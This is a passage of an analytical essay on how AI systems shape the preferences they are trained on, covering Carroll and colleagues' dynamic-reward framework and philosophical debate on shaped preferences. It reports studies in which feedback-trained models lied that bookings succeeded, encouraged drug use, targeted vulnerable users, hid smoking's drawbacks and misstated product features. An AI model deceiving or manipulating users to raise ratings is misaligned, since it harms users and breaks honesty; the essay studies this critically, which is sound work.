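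In a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, they can. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods, because her ratings will reflect all of these.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′.
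- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a reward function, with a different one for each θ.

The system can influence a person through T, since its action can change θ. Because each θ has its own R_θ, every version of a person can evaluate every step, including steps where she is in a different frame of mind. Alice can say today what she thinks of eating a burger next March, regardless of what she will think then. For the annotator, one θ could be her taste before a year of reading chatbot answers, and another could be her taste afterwards.

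A policy is optimal by θ if it maximizes the expected sum of R_θ over the horizon. If a single policy is optimal by every θ the person could come to have, the system can follow it. If there is no such policy, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which θ should count.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to. At each step, a recommender system can either show him conspiracy videos, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone, in which case he returns to his original frame of mind or stays in it. Bob in his original frame of mind and Bob as a believer score these actions as follows.

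| | Leave him alone | Show him the videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he becomes a believer, but once converted he wants to see them at every step, even if he stops believing. No policy is optimal under both reward functions, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose developers train the system to maximize the sum of Bob's scores, and Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are trained roughly this way. The first video scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, showing the videos every time earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10H. Leaving him alone earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but over three or more,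 the system earns more by showing the videos and changing his preferences (100 against 30 over three steps, and 800 against 100 over ten).

Calling Bob better off because he spends nearly all his time enjoying himself assumes that we can add up the scores of different Bobs as if they used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with a purely numerical example, which flattery can illustrate. Suppose a user gives plain answers 5 points and flattering ones 0. Each flattering answer leaves her in a generous mood, in which she gives plain answers 25 and flattering ones 20. In either mood she prefers plain answers by five points. Over ten steps, a chatbot that never flatters her scores 50 points, while one that flatters her every time except the last scores 185. A system that maximizes total points would therefore flatter her even though she never wants it to and there is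 no normative ambiguity about what it should do.

Another reply is that −100 understates the original Bob's objection. If he knew that the first video would lead to years of watching more, he might give it −10,000. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his way of life, and the original Bob could respond again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this back-and-forth has no natural end.

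### The poet who hates poetry

A system that serves only the preferences a person starts with, so that it gains nothing by changing them, can still lead that person into a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. An assistant that considered only his initial preferences would do so, even though he'll hate being a poet once he becomes one.

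By Derek's original preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The assistant changes his preferences while serving them, and he ends up scoring his own life at −10 per step. His original preferences don't count this misery, so the policy would be the same even if the misery were a thousand times worse. A defender could say that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and chose it anyway. That is a good reason to help him try it, but not to keep pushing him after years of regret.

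Original preferences can also be bad. If Bob is already a believer when the developer learns his reward function, the system will keep showing him the videos. If he then loses interest by chance, it will convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to doubt them.

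### Eight objectives

The table shows what a system would do for Bob and Derek under each of the eight objectives, assuming both start with their original preferences and Bob's horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Real-time** | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | It pays to make people easier to please |
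| **Final** | The person's at the end, for every step | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| **Initial** | The person's at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | It locks in old preferences and ignores later misery |
| **Natural-shift** | The one he would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | It gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences |
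| **Constrained** | The person's at each step, but the system may not change how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |
| **Myopic** | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Some harmful influence pays off in one step |
| **Privileged** | One chosen version's, for every step | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and may choose badly |
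| **Unambiguously desirable** | Every version's, compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | One version can block what all the others want |

Under the final objective, the best-scoring plan for Derek is strange. It keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, presumably because he then becomes ambitious again and approves of all those years of poetry.

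The privileged objective avoids such oddities only if someone can identify the right version of the person. One candidate is the person we would be if we knew more and thought faster, an ideal that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. Because that person is hypothetical, nobody can collect ratings from them.

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to permit good influence without first defining it. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every θ the person could come to have, it scores at least as well as doing nothing:

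EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as measured by θ, and π_noop is the policy of never acting. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one where any change that is better for one version of the person is worse for another. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The rule extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge is probably acceptable if people think it beneficial both before and after it.

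For Bob and Derek, inaction is the only policy that passes. The reason for this caution is odd, because the converted Bob has a veto even though he'll exist only if the system creates him. If someone could become a fanatic, that possible fanatic can block policies that every likelier version of the person would welcome.

### Compared with doing nothing

Several of these objectives rely on a comparison with inaction, as does Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence. A policy influences a person if it gives her cognitive states over time (θ₀, θ₁, …) a different probability distribution from the one they would have under the inaction policy, π_noop. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy optimal for it influences her. The definition includes side effects, since the system doesn't have to aim at the change.

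The comparison is easy to write down, but inaction is hard to define for a chatbot. It could mean that the chatbot refuses to answer, or that the company withdraws it, in which case many users would switch to a competitor. In an example about clickbait, the framework's designers treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The definition of a shaped preference has the same difficulty, since nobody can observe what the annotator would have liked if she had never read a chatbot's answer.

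Preferences that develop without the system may not be good ones either. If Bob's friends were going to make him a conspiracy theorist anyway, the natural-shift objective would score the videos by his new preferences once he had converted, and the system would score best by recommending conspiracy videos.

A randomized trial in which some users get a new model later than others could show how the new model changes people's preferences compared with the old one, but not compared with having no chatbot at all.

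### How far ahead the system plans

With a horizon of one or two steps, a system that optimizes the real-time objective doesn't influence Bob. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove some incentives to influence people, either because the influence takes too long to carry out or because there is too little time for it to increase total reward. For example, a system can't learn a ten-step plan for changing someone's mind if its training counts reward over only five steps.

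A theorem in the paper shows how strong the opposite pressure is. It covers problems with two reward functions and a change that the person can't reverse. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy under the real-time objective brings about the change. Influencing the person lowers the reward only once, while the gain accumulates, so even a tiny gain per step eventually outweighs the loss. If the converted Bob gave the videos 11 points instead of 100, just above the 10 that the original Bob gives to being left alone, converting him would still yield more total reward from the 112th step on.

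Some influence works immediately, however. A clickbait headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations later. A system that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. They warn that longer horizons might also make it worthwhile for the system to build up an addictive habit in users, which takes more time.

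Steadily lengthening or shortening the horizon isn't a reliable way to find the best one. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as if a novelty were wearing off. Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

A system may also plan further ahead than its designers think. Suppose a recommender system picks each video to maximize the predicted length of the user's whole session, and the company keeps retraining the predictor on actual sessions. The system chooses one video at a time, but the prediction includes the effects of later choices. With accurate predictions and enough rounds of retraining, the system ends up with the same policy as one that planned over the whole session. Real predictions are noisy and users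 keep changing, so this may happen only partly in practice. But a chatbot company that selects answers by whether users come back next month shouldn't assume that its system optimizes only for immediate effects.

### Judged by the person who has read the answer

An annotator can judge an answer only after reading it, and by then it may have affected her. It may have convinced her that it is accurate, or that the risk it left out doesn't matter. In the framework's terms, she starts in state θ₀, each word of the answer can change her state slightly, and she scores the whole answer from her final state, θ_H. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare ordinary RLHF to the final objective. Training favors answers she approves of after reading them, whether because they are good or because they flatter her, sound authoritative or hide information.

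The comparison depends on treating each word, or piece of a word, as a step. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks myopic, because it rewards only the next reply. If users rate every reply and the developer trains on the total for the conversation, the training resembles the real-time objective. The researchers acknowledge that these correspondences are loose.

They also have to assume that each annotator returns to the same starting state before reading the next answer, which isn't true of the annotator who came to like lists over a year. Ordinary RLHF gives a model an incentive to sway her about the answer she is reading, but no direct incentive to make her easier to please next year. Her change of taste is more like an accident, unless the company also selects for something long-term, such as whether people keep using the product.

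Developers can retrain a reward model on fresh preferences, which helps if the old data are out of date, but this doesn't undo lock-in once the changed person endorses the change. If a developer surveys the converted Bob, he'll give the videos +100 and ask for more. The new reward model will predict his answers accurately, and the system trained on it will keep him as he is. The same can happen to a whole population whose views have converged. The developer could stop the videos for a while and ask again, and in this example Bob's original preferences would return and he would object. But the developer would then have two sincere and contradictory answers, and would still need a reason to follow one of them.

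Refusing to retrain doesn't solve the problem either, because an assistant with an outdated model of its user can hold her back, as in the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues.

### Models that learned to work on their users

The framework shows which policies score best, but a real system might never find them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training finds them. The researchers let a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users played by other language models, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process.

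Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Simulated users disliked hearing that a flight booking had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. When users wanted encouragement to take drugs, it learned to encourage them. When only 2% of the simulated users in these therapy-style conversations rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and treated almost everyone else properly.

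These cases mostly exploit what users already want or can't see. In a third setting, which is closer to Bob's, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she then tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made her much more likely to try it. It raised its later ratings by changing the person who gave them, and it needed only two turns. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and their simulated users were built to reward bad behavior. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it.

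Fixing the problem was harder than the researchers expected. Adding safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than one or two turns did. Long-horizon influence may be easier to train than it looked in 2024. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to persuade simulated people over several turns. It checks the simulated person's beliefs during the conversation and rewards the persuader for progress. This worked substantially better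 than rewarding only the outcome, and the skill carried over to simulated people played by other models. Persuasion was the goal of the training, so the result doesn't show that models would learn it from thumbs-ups.

Experiments with a simulated shop separate changed preferences from changed beliefs. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the value of what customers bought fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying something without a required feature scores −1. One trained assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they gave ratings largely solved the problem.

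These customers wanted the same features throughout, and the assistant misled them about which products had those features. Hindsight helps with that, because a customer who gets the television home can see that it isn't 8K. It wouldn't help Bob, because waiting longer before asking him for a rating only makes it more likely that he has been converted by the time he gives it.

Further evidence comes from a commercial chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly to predict and win "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on a message. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline.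 It was also more bubbly in tone and scored lower on the researchers' measures of helpfulness and safety. When pushed too far, the training produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users often leave hearts when they say goodbye, so a model can get more hearts by writing affectionate goodbyes, without changing anyone's taste. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on developing deployed chatbots, describes a similar bias in thumbs-ups. It also found that users tend to rate the final answer and not the clarifying questions before it, so a reward model trained on their ratings favors long answers over asking what the user meant. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

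Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the versions, so they could have tested whether people who spent weeks with the bubbly version came to want bubbly answers. They counted hearts instead, but hearts can rise either because the model has changed what users want or because it has learned when they click.

### The same numbers for corruption and education

An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once exercise has given her energy, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she'll be too tired to like it.

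These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two problems have the same mathematical structure. Yet many people who would leave Bob alone would let the trainer nudge Diana. Any objective that depends only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores must lead to the same choice in both cases, which means either converting Bob and nudging Diana or doing neither.

Education can produce the same pattern of scores. The programmer who used to delete tests as clutter might have given the first one −100, and after a few had caught serious mistakes, she might give each new one +100. The scores alone don't show that she learned something true while Bob came to believe something false. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, the mathematics may not be enough to identify it.

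One response is that the framework creates the problem by splitting a person into several reward functions. A designer could instead include θ in the state and use a single reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen an objective, if the state also includes the whole history. But the single function then depends on which objective the designer chose. For example, scoring each step by the person's current θ is the same as using the real-time objective, under which the system converts Bob.

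A better objection is that the descriptions of Bob and Diana leave out important facts: the videos are false, exercise is good for Diana, and she may have hired the trainer precisely because she knew she'd resist. With those facts included, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that developers could include everything relevant or get people to express it in scores. The objection seems right in principle, and it narrows the conclusion. Their argument shows that a record of what people prefer, however complete, can lack the information needed to tell corruption from education, but not that there is no difference between the two.

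The scores don't reflect how the change came about. Each R_θ evaluates actions and their results, but doesn't separately represent what the person thinks of moving from one θ to another. A hidden advert and an honest argument could lead to the same new preference with the same scores, although Colburn would call only the first a covert influence. The researchers suggest letting people evaluate such transitions directly, which would let Bob object to how he was converted as well as to the videos.

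Later work has mostly built on this point. Kanwal and Tran argue that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one version of this "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a user's tastes towards its own commercial or political goals and then appears to be doing what she wishes. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the study of repeated choices about kidney patients, reaches a similar view about changes that no AI caused. Whether a developer should follow someone's new moral judgment depends on why it changed. She may have thought more carefully or stopped considering some of the information, and her choices alone may not reveal which.

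## Does shaping by a model remove a preference's authority?

A record of people's choices can't separate corruption from education, so a developer needs some other way to decide which shaped preferences to trust. The simplest rule would be to distrust all of them, and there is a tempting argument for it:

1. Earlier models have shaped many of the preferences that developers train on.
2. A preference gives less reason to act on it, or none, if the process that formed it bypassed the person's judgment or didn't respond to what makes an answer good.
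3. Shaping by a model's outputs is such a process.
4. So these preferences should count for less in training, or not at all.

The evidence for the first premise is firm only for the influence of text that people are looking at or have just seen, such as suggested labels and biased autocomplete. It is a reasonable guess that years of reading chatbot output have also changed what annotators like. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the rest of the argument.

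The second premise describes two separate faults. A process can bypass judgment, as the hidden advert in the cinema does, because the woman never gets to consider it. A process can also fail to respond to quality, which means it would have produced the same preference however good or bad the thing was. The annotator's preference for lists may have this second fault, since the annotator might now prefer long, unbroken paragraphs if chatbots had spent the past year writing them. The programmer's preference for tests doesn't have it, because the programmer would have gone on deleting them if they had never caught a mistake. A process can have one fault without the other. For example, a student may think hard about everything her teacher tells her and still end up with whatever taste the teacher happened to have.

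### What a suspect origin proves

One objection is that a preference's origin doesn't settle whether it is good. People can pick up true beliefs from horoscopes, and philosophers use the term *genetic fallacy* for rejecting a view merely because of where it came from.

There is a similar dispute about morality. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that our values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which doesn't track moral truth. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You shouldn't conclude that the belief is false (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you no longer have any reason to hold it. The news about the pill is an *undercutting defeater*,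 which removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite.

Shaping can undercut a vote in the same way. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that lists help readers follow advice. An annotator who has never read a chatbot would choose the list 70% of the time if lists help and 40% of the time if they don't, so her vote for the list raises the probability that lists help from 50% to 64%. Now suppose that a year of reading chatbots raises those figures to 90% and 75%. Her vote for the list then raises the probability only to 55%. If she would choose the list equally often whether or not lists help, her vote leaves the probability at 50%, so it is not evidence for or against lists.

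However, exposure makes her votes against lists more informative. If the annotator who is used to lists rejects one, the probability that lists help falls to 29%, while the same vote from the newcomer lowers it only to 33%. A developer who threw out all her votes would lose her votes against lists, which are the most useful.

Debunking also requires something that people can be wrong about. Dale and Saad point out that nobody could debunk etiquette this way, because people's attitudes determine what counts as good manners. A taste in layout is more like etiquette than like botany. If the developer wants to know what users enjoy, how they came to enjoy it doesn't make the answer wrong.

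Dale and Saad also consider excluding people's preferences from a vote. If discredited beliefs about outsiders had thoroughly shaped someone's preferences, a procedure for combining preferences might leave that person's out. But debunking can also count against an exclusion if the wish to exclude someone came from a bias. A developer who wants to ignore people who like bullet points should therefore ask where her own dislike of them came from, since she may have picked it up on a writing course.

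### Everyone's taste comes from somewhere

Another objection is that the argument applies too broadly. Novels, teachers, friends and adverts also shape people's tastes, often without anyone giving it much thought. If such influence removed a preference's authority, developers could train on hardly any human preferences, and restaurants would have little reason to cook what their customers like.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made this objection in a dispute about consumer goods, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He wrote that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. Nobody wanted to read novels before novels existed, so if a want is unimportant because production created it, literature is unimportant too.

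The argument's defender can reply that she objects only to shaping that bypasses judgment or ignores quality, as some adverts do. If a man prefers a branded painkiller only because he remembers the jingle, his preference is poor evidence that the branded pill works better than a cheaper one with the same ingredients.

This is a good reply, but it undermines the premise that shaping by a model always has one of these faults. A model's outputs can shape a preference in six ways, and two of them, argument and learning, usually work through a person's judgment and can leave her better informed, as happened with the programmer. The argument can therefore apply only to some shaped preferences, unless chatbots are a special case.

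### When the contestant trains the judge

Chatbots do seem special in one respect, because their answers influence the people whose judgments train the next chatbot. A library, by contrast, doesn't rewrite its novels to suit the taste its readers acquired from them.

Hayek was replying to Galbraith (1958), who made a classic version of this point in *The Dependence Effect*. Galbraith accepted wants with strange origins. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots every morning, finding him some would be admirable. It would be different if the man had bred the demons himself and his efforts to satisfy them stirred them up further. "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants," Galbraith concluded. He compared economists who call for more production to a man who collects money for hospital beds while refusing to notice that the town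 doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

Galbraith's example of the doctor proves less than he wanted, because the people the doctor has run over still need beds. The doctor's driving only means that a full hospital is no longer evidence of how well he serves the town. Similarly, the podcaster who can no longer write easily still needs a script by Thursday, but the company can't cite his demand as proof that complete scripts were the better product.

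Hayek conceded that Galbraith's argument would have some force if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. He thought none could, because rival producers and other consumers influence people too. Econlib's biography of Galbraith gives the example of General Motors. In 1967 Galbraith wrote that the company's designs were the fashion in cars, but by 2005 its share of the US market had fallen from about half to less than a quarter.

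Hayek's argument is less reassuring for chatbots because it relies on rivals that influence people in different ways and on friends whose tastes come from other sources. If several companies' chatbots write alike because similar annotators trained them, and a user's friends read them too, then both protections are weaker. The industry as a whole might push people's tastes in one direction, even if no single company determined them.

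A model that shapes the preferences it is trained on is like a contestant in a piano competition who used to teach the judge. She may know more about music than anyone else in the hall, and she will hear his wrong notes. But if she prefers his phrasing to a rival's, the organizers learn little, because even if she is honest, she would probably prefer it when it was no better. Rossi (2024) makes a similar comparison in *Critical Responsiveness*. A scholar may be the best critic of her own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely on her review of it.

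An annotator's position is slightly different because, in ordinary RLHF, the same family of models writes both answers. She can't favor a familiar model over an unfamiliar one, but she can favor the answer that is more like what she is used to. That makes her votes on layout suspect, though she may judge which of two lists gives better advice as well as ever. The competition is more like sites such as Arena, where someone used to one company's chatbot may compare it with a rival's.

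Suppose a ruler owns every newspaper and writes every schoolbook, and after thirty years most people sincerely support him. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats an AI system's legitimacy as depending partly on whether the people living under it accept its authority as justified. The ruler would meet that condition. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the power it is meant to justify. As Newey explains in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Williams proposed asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force.

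Rossi defends a version of this principle by arguing that people whose ruler controls what they know are unreliable judges of whether he rules well. This gives them some reason to withdraw their support for him, but it doesn't directly show that his government is bad. The political theorists Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene disagree with the principle. They argue that a government that generates its own support can still be legitimate if it acts in line with its people's values and they can see that it does. They have a point, since every stable country teaches children to respect its institutions. Rossi accepts that people often acquire such beliefs in faultless ways, so he reserves most of his suspicion for societies where power is very unequal.

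The case of the ruler matters most for questions about a company's own power, and less for preferences such as a taste for bullet points, which don't support anyone's rule. If people who rely on a chatbot say that its maker should be free to decide how AI behaves, the product may have helped produce that support.

Finally, suppose a composer's first symphony baffles its audience, but after ten years of his concerts they love his music. He shaped their taste, but few of us would call their applause worthless, because they seem to have learned to hear things they used to miss. It would be good evidence of this if they could tell his better pieces from his worse ones and booed a lazy fourth symphony. He would then have taught them a standard that his own work can fail to meet, rather than only teaching them to like him and applaud anything with his name on it.

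So a system can help shape its scorer's preferences without invalidating the score, provided the scorer can still mark it down. The programmer can, because she now rejects code with useless tests. The annotator can if she rejects lists with empty headings, but not if she accepts any list. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine doctors who are losing this ability. Junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI's annotations, while senior ones get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. A biopsy could still expose the mistakes they share, but there is no comparable test for a taste in prose. A company that benefits from its users' approval should therefore look for evidence that they can mark its model down.

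### Whether anyone meant it

Shaping a preference on purpose isn't necessarily worse than shaping it by accident. As Hayek noted, schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature, and hardly anyone objects. And a kitchen scale that reads too high misleads the cook just as much whether someone dropped it or tampered with it. Rossi likewise writes that powerful people may distort others' view of society "deliberately or not".

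Intent matters to a vote's reliability mainly as a clue, because someone who wants to change your mind will look for whatever works, whether or not it is true. Training can select for whatever works without anyone intending it. In the simulations described earlier, a model learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking because this raised its ratings, though nobody had told it to.

Intent matters more to whether the company is to blame and whether it has kept its promises. If a company promises to follow a citizens' panel's decisions and then tries to give the members the tastes it prefers, it has betrayed their trust, even if they would have reached the same decisions anyway.

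### A self without chatbots

There may also be no unshaped preference to compare a shaped one with. Without chatbots, other reading would have shaped the annotator's taste instead. If something shapes her taste in every case, it seems arbitrary to call one result distorted.

But doctors can measure how much smoking raises the risk of cancer without finding anyone who has breathed only clean air. Likewise, a developer only needs to know what difference one influence makes, which a randomized trial could estimate. The objection is stronger against the more ambitious plan of restoring what people would otherwise have wanted. A trial might show that chatbots raise the share of people who prefer lists from 60% to 75%, but it couldn't show that 60% is the right figure.

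In "Constructive Alignment", Kanwal and Tran compare how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed under some reference policy. For a tutoring system, they suggest, the baseline might be a human tutor. They concede that non-intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. Choosing a baseline is therefore partly a judgment about what is good for people.

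In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggests a way to decide that doesn't require an unshaped self. When he was considering whether to adopt a child, he thought of himself as a group made up of his present self and the self he might become, who could have different values. Both selves' values can then count, even though experience has shaped each of them. This approach is attractive when a person is making his own decision, but less so when a company's product determines which future self's values are counted, as the recommender system did with Bob.

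### Who steered the change

Another approach judges a change in values by how it came about, not by the new value. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable. The post is part of *The Value Change Problem*, a series whose main claim is that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. In Ammann's view, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it.

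Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully, free to give up at any time. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps showing, and becomes obsessed. She considers the first change legitimate, the second illegitimate, and the third somewhere in between. The annotator is most like the third person, because the annotator never set out to like lists and couldn't have stopped reading chatbot answers without quitting her job.

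Readers of the posts offered counterexamples. In one, you get a million dollars for taking a pill that makes you 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next easier to accept, so you could freely choose every step towards becoming someone you would have dreaded. The podcaster's case is milder, but he also chose each step, because he asked for every script himself. In another, a patient freely takes an antidepressant that, by bad luck, gives him schizophrenia, a result he hardly chose.

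Other cases suggest that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't control it. One reader compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might approve of the change beforehand and still approve of it afterwards with full knowledge. Another reader pointed out that people take on the values of almost any group they join, mostly without deciding to, and that this is usually fine.

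Ammann sees the appeal of the bridge example but keeps her standard. She doubts that each of us has a single, fully informed self whose approval could serve as the standard instead. She accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, and she presents it as a starting point rather than a complete account.

The counterexamples show that steering a change is neither sufficient nor necessary to make it acceptable. Steering is still a good sign that the change is the person's own, but it doesn't show that the person is right, because people can carefully steer themselves into a mistake. Ammann's standard is therefore more useful for deciding whether a preference is someone's own than for finding out whether lists work.

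### Silencing users

Discounting people's preferences because a chatbot shaped them may also be paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's stated wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing, but leaves both questions open. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a developer who ignored everyone whose preferences chatbots have shaped might have very few people left to consult. It would be odd to let people who have avoided chatbots decide how chatbots should answer everyone else.

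Ammann's warning about preventing legitimate change strengthens this objection. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which a simple measure of something people care about narrows their attention to what it measures. For example, a human recruiter sorting job applications might discover partway through that she values something the company's criteria leave out, but an AI given those criteria will keep applying them. Similarly, a reward model will go on rewarding what people used to want if its developer treats every newly acquired taste as contamination. *Moral Change or Noise?* adds that users are likely to lose trust in an AI that misses legitimate changes in their moral views.

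Refusing a user the list she asked for would be paternalistic, but a company can give her the list without treating her click as a reason to give lists to everyone else. This partly answers the charge of paternalism. Users mostly have no mandate to decide how a chatbot treats other people, so she loses nothing she was entitled to. Current practice also ignores most people. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that aligning AI with aggregate preferences means aligning it with whichever preferences "annotation budgets happened to sample".

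Somebody's taste has to determine how the chatbot answers by default. If the company doesn't use users' votes, it will probably rely on the taste of its staff, who read chatbot answers all day and may have had their own taste shaped by them.

Dale and Saad advise that an AI responding to debunking arguments should err toward changing its values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe. Much less is at stake with bullet points, but their advice suggests that a developer who doesn't know how far chatbots have shifted people's tastes has reason to discount those tastes only slightly. That assumes she can correct for discounting too little later, which becomes harder if repeated training is entrenching the tastes in the meantime.

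### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the system's behavior rather than the votes. They think AI will unavoidably influence people's preferences, so they want to govern that influence. They propose that an AI system should improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints. It should avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and avoid leading her down a path she will later regret. It may not change her preferences too much or too fast, or make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

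Their limit on shifting preferences shows how hard such rules are to write. Let θ_t be a person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ the reference policy. The gap between the two at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where d is a measure of distance and E is the expected value under each policy. The gaps may not add up to more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a cap, δ_max.

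Suppose support for lists would have stayed at 60% under the reference policy, but a new model raises it by one point a month until it reaches 75%. Over those 15 months, the monthly gaps add up to 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 points. If support then stays at 75%, the gap uses another 15 points of the budget every month, even though nobody's taste is still changing. Over a long enough period, any lasting change would exceed a fixed budget, even if people had learned something useful, as the programmer did.

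Kanwal and Tran introduce the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. With a cap of five points, the slow rise would break the rule in the sixth month, while a sudden jump of five points on the first day would be allowed. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the monthly change in the gap.

The constraint on factual beliefs separates learning from corruption better, because the conspiracy videos that converted Bob violate it and the tests that taught the programmer don't. But it covers only factual errors, so it can't settle questions of taste. Kanwal and Tran leave open the thresholds, the distance measure and the baseline, and they describe the five constraints as one possible set.

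Even a finished version wouldn't help a developer decide what to do with votes she has already collected, because they come from people whose chatbots had no such limits. But if companies limited their models' influence in this way, they would have less reason to suspect the votes they collected afterwards.

### What is left of the argument

The argument doesn't discredit all shaped preferences, because some shaping improves people's judgment and some affects only tastes that can't be right or wrong. But shaping does weaken a preference's authority when it damages whatever gave the preference that authority. What gives a preference authority depends on why the developer is consulting people.

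If annotators are there to stand in for the designers, the argument adds little, because a vote then loses its authority whenever it differs from what the designers would choose. This holds whatever caused the difference, even if the annotator's taste has improved.

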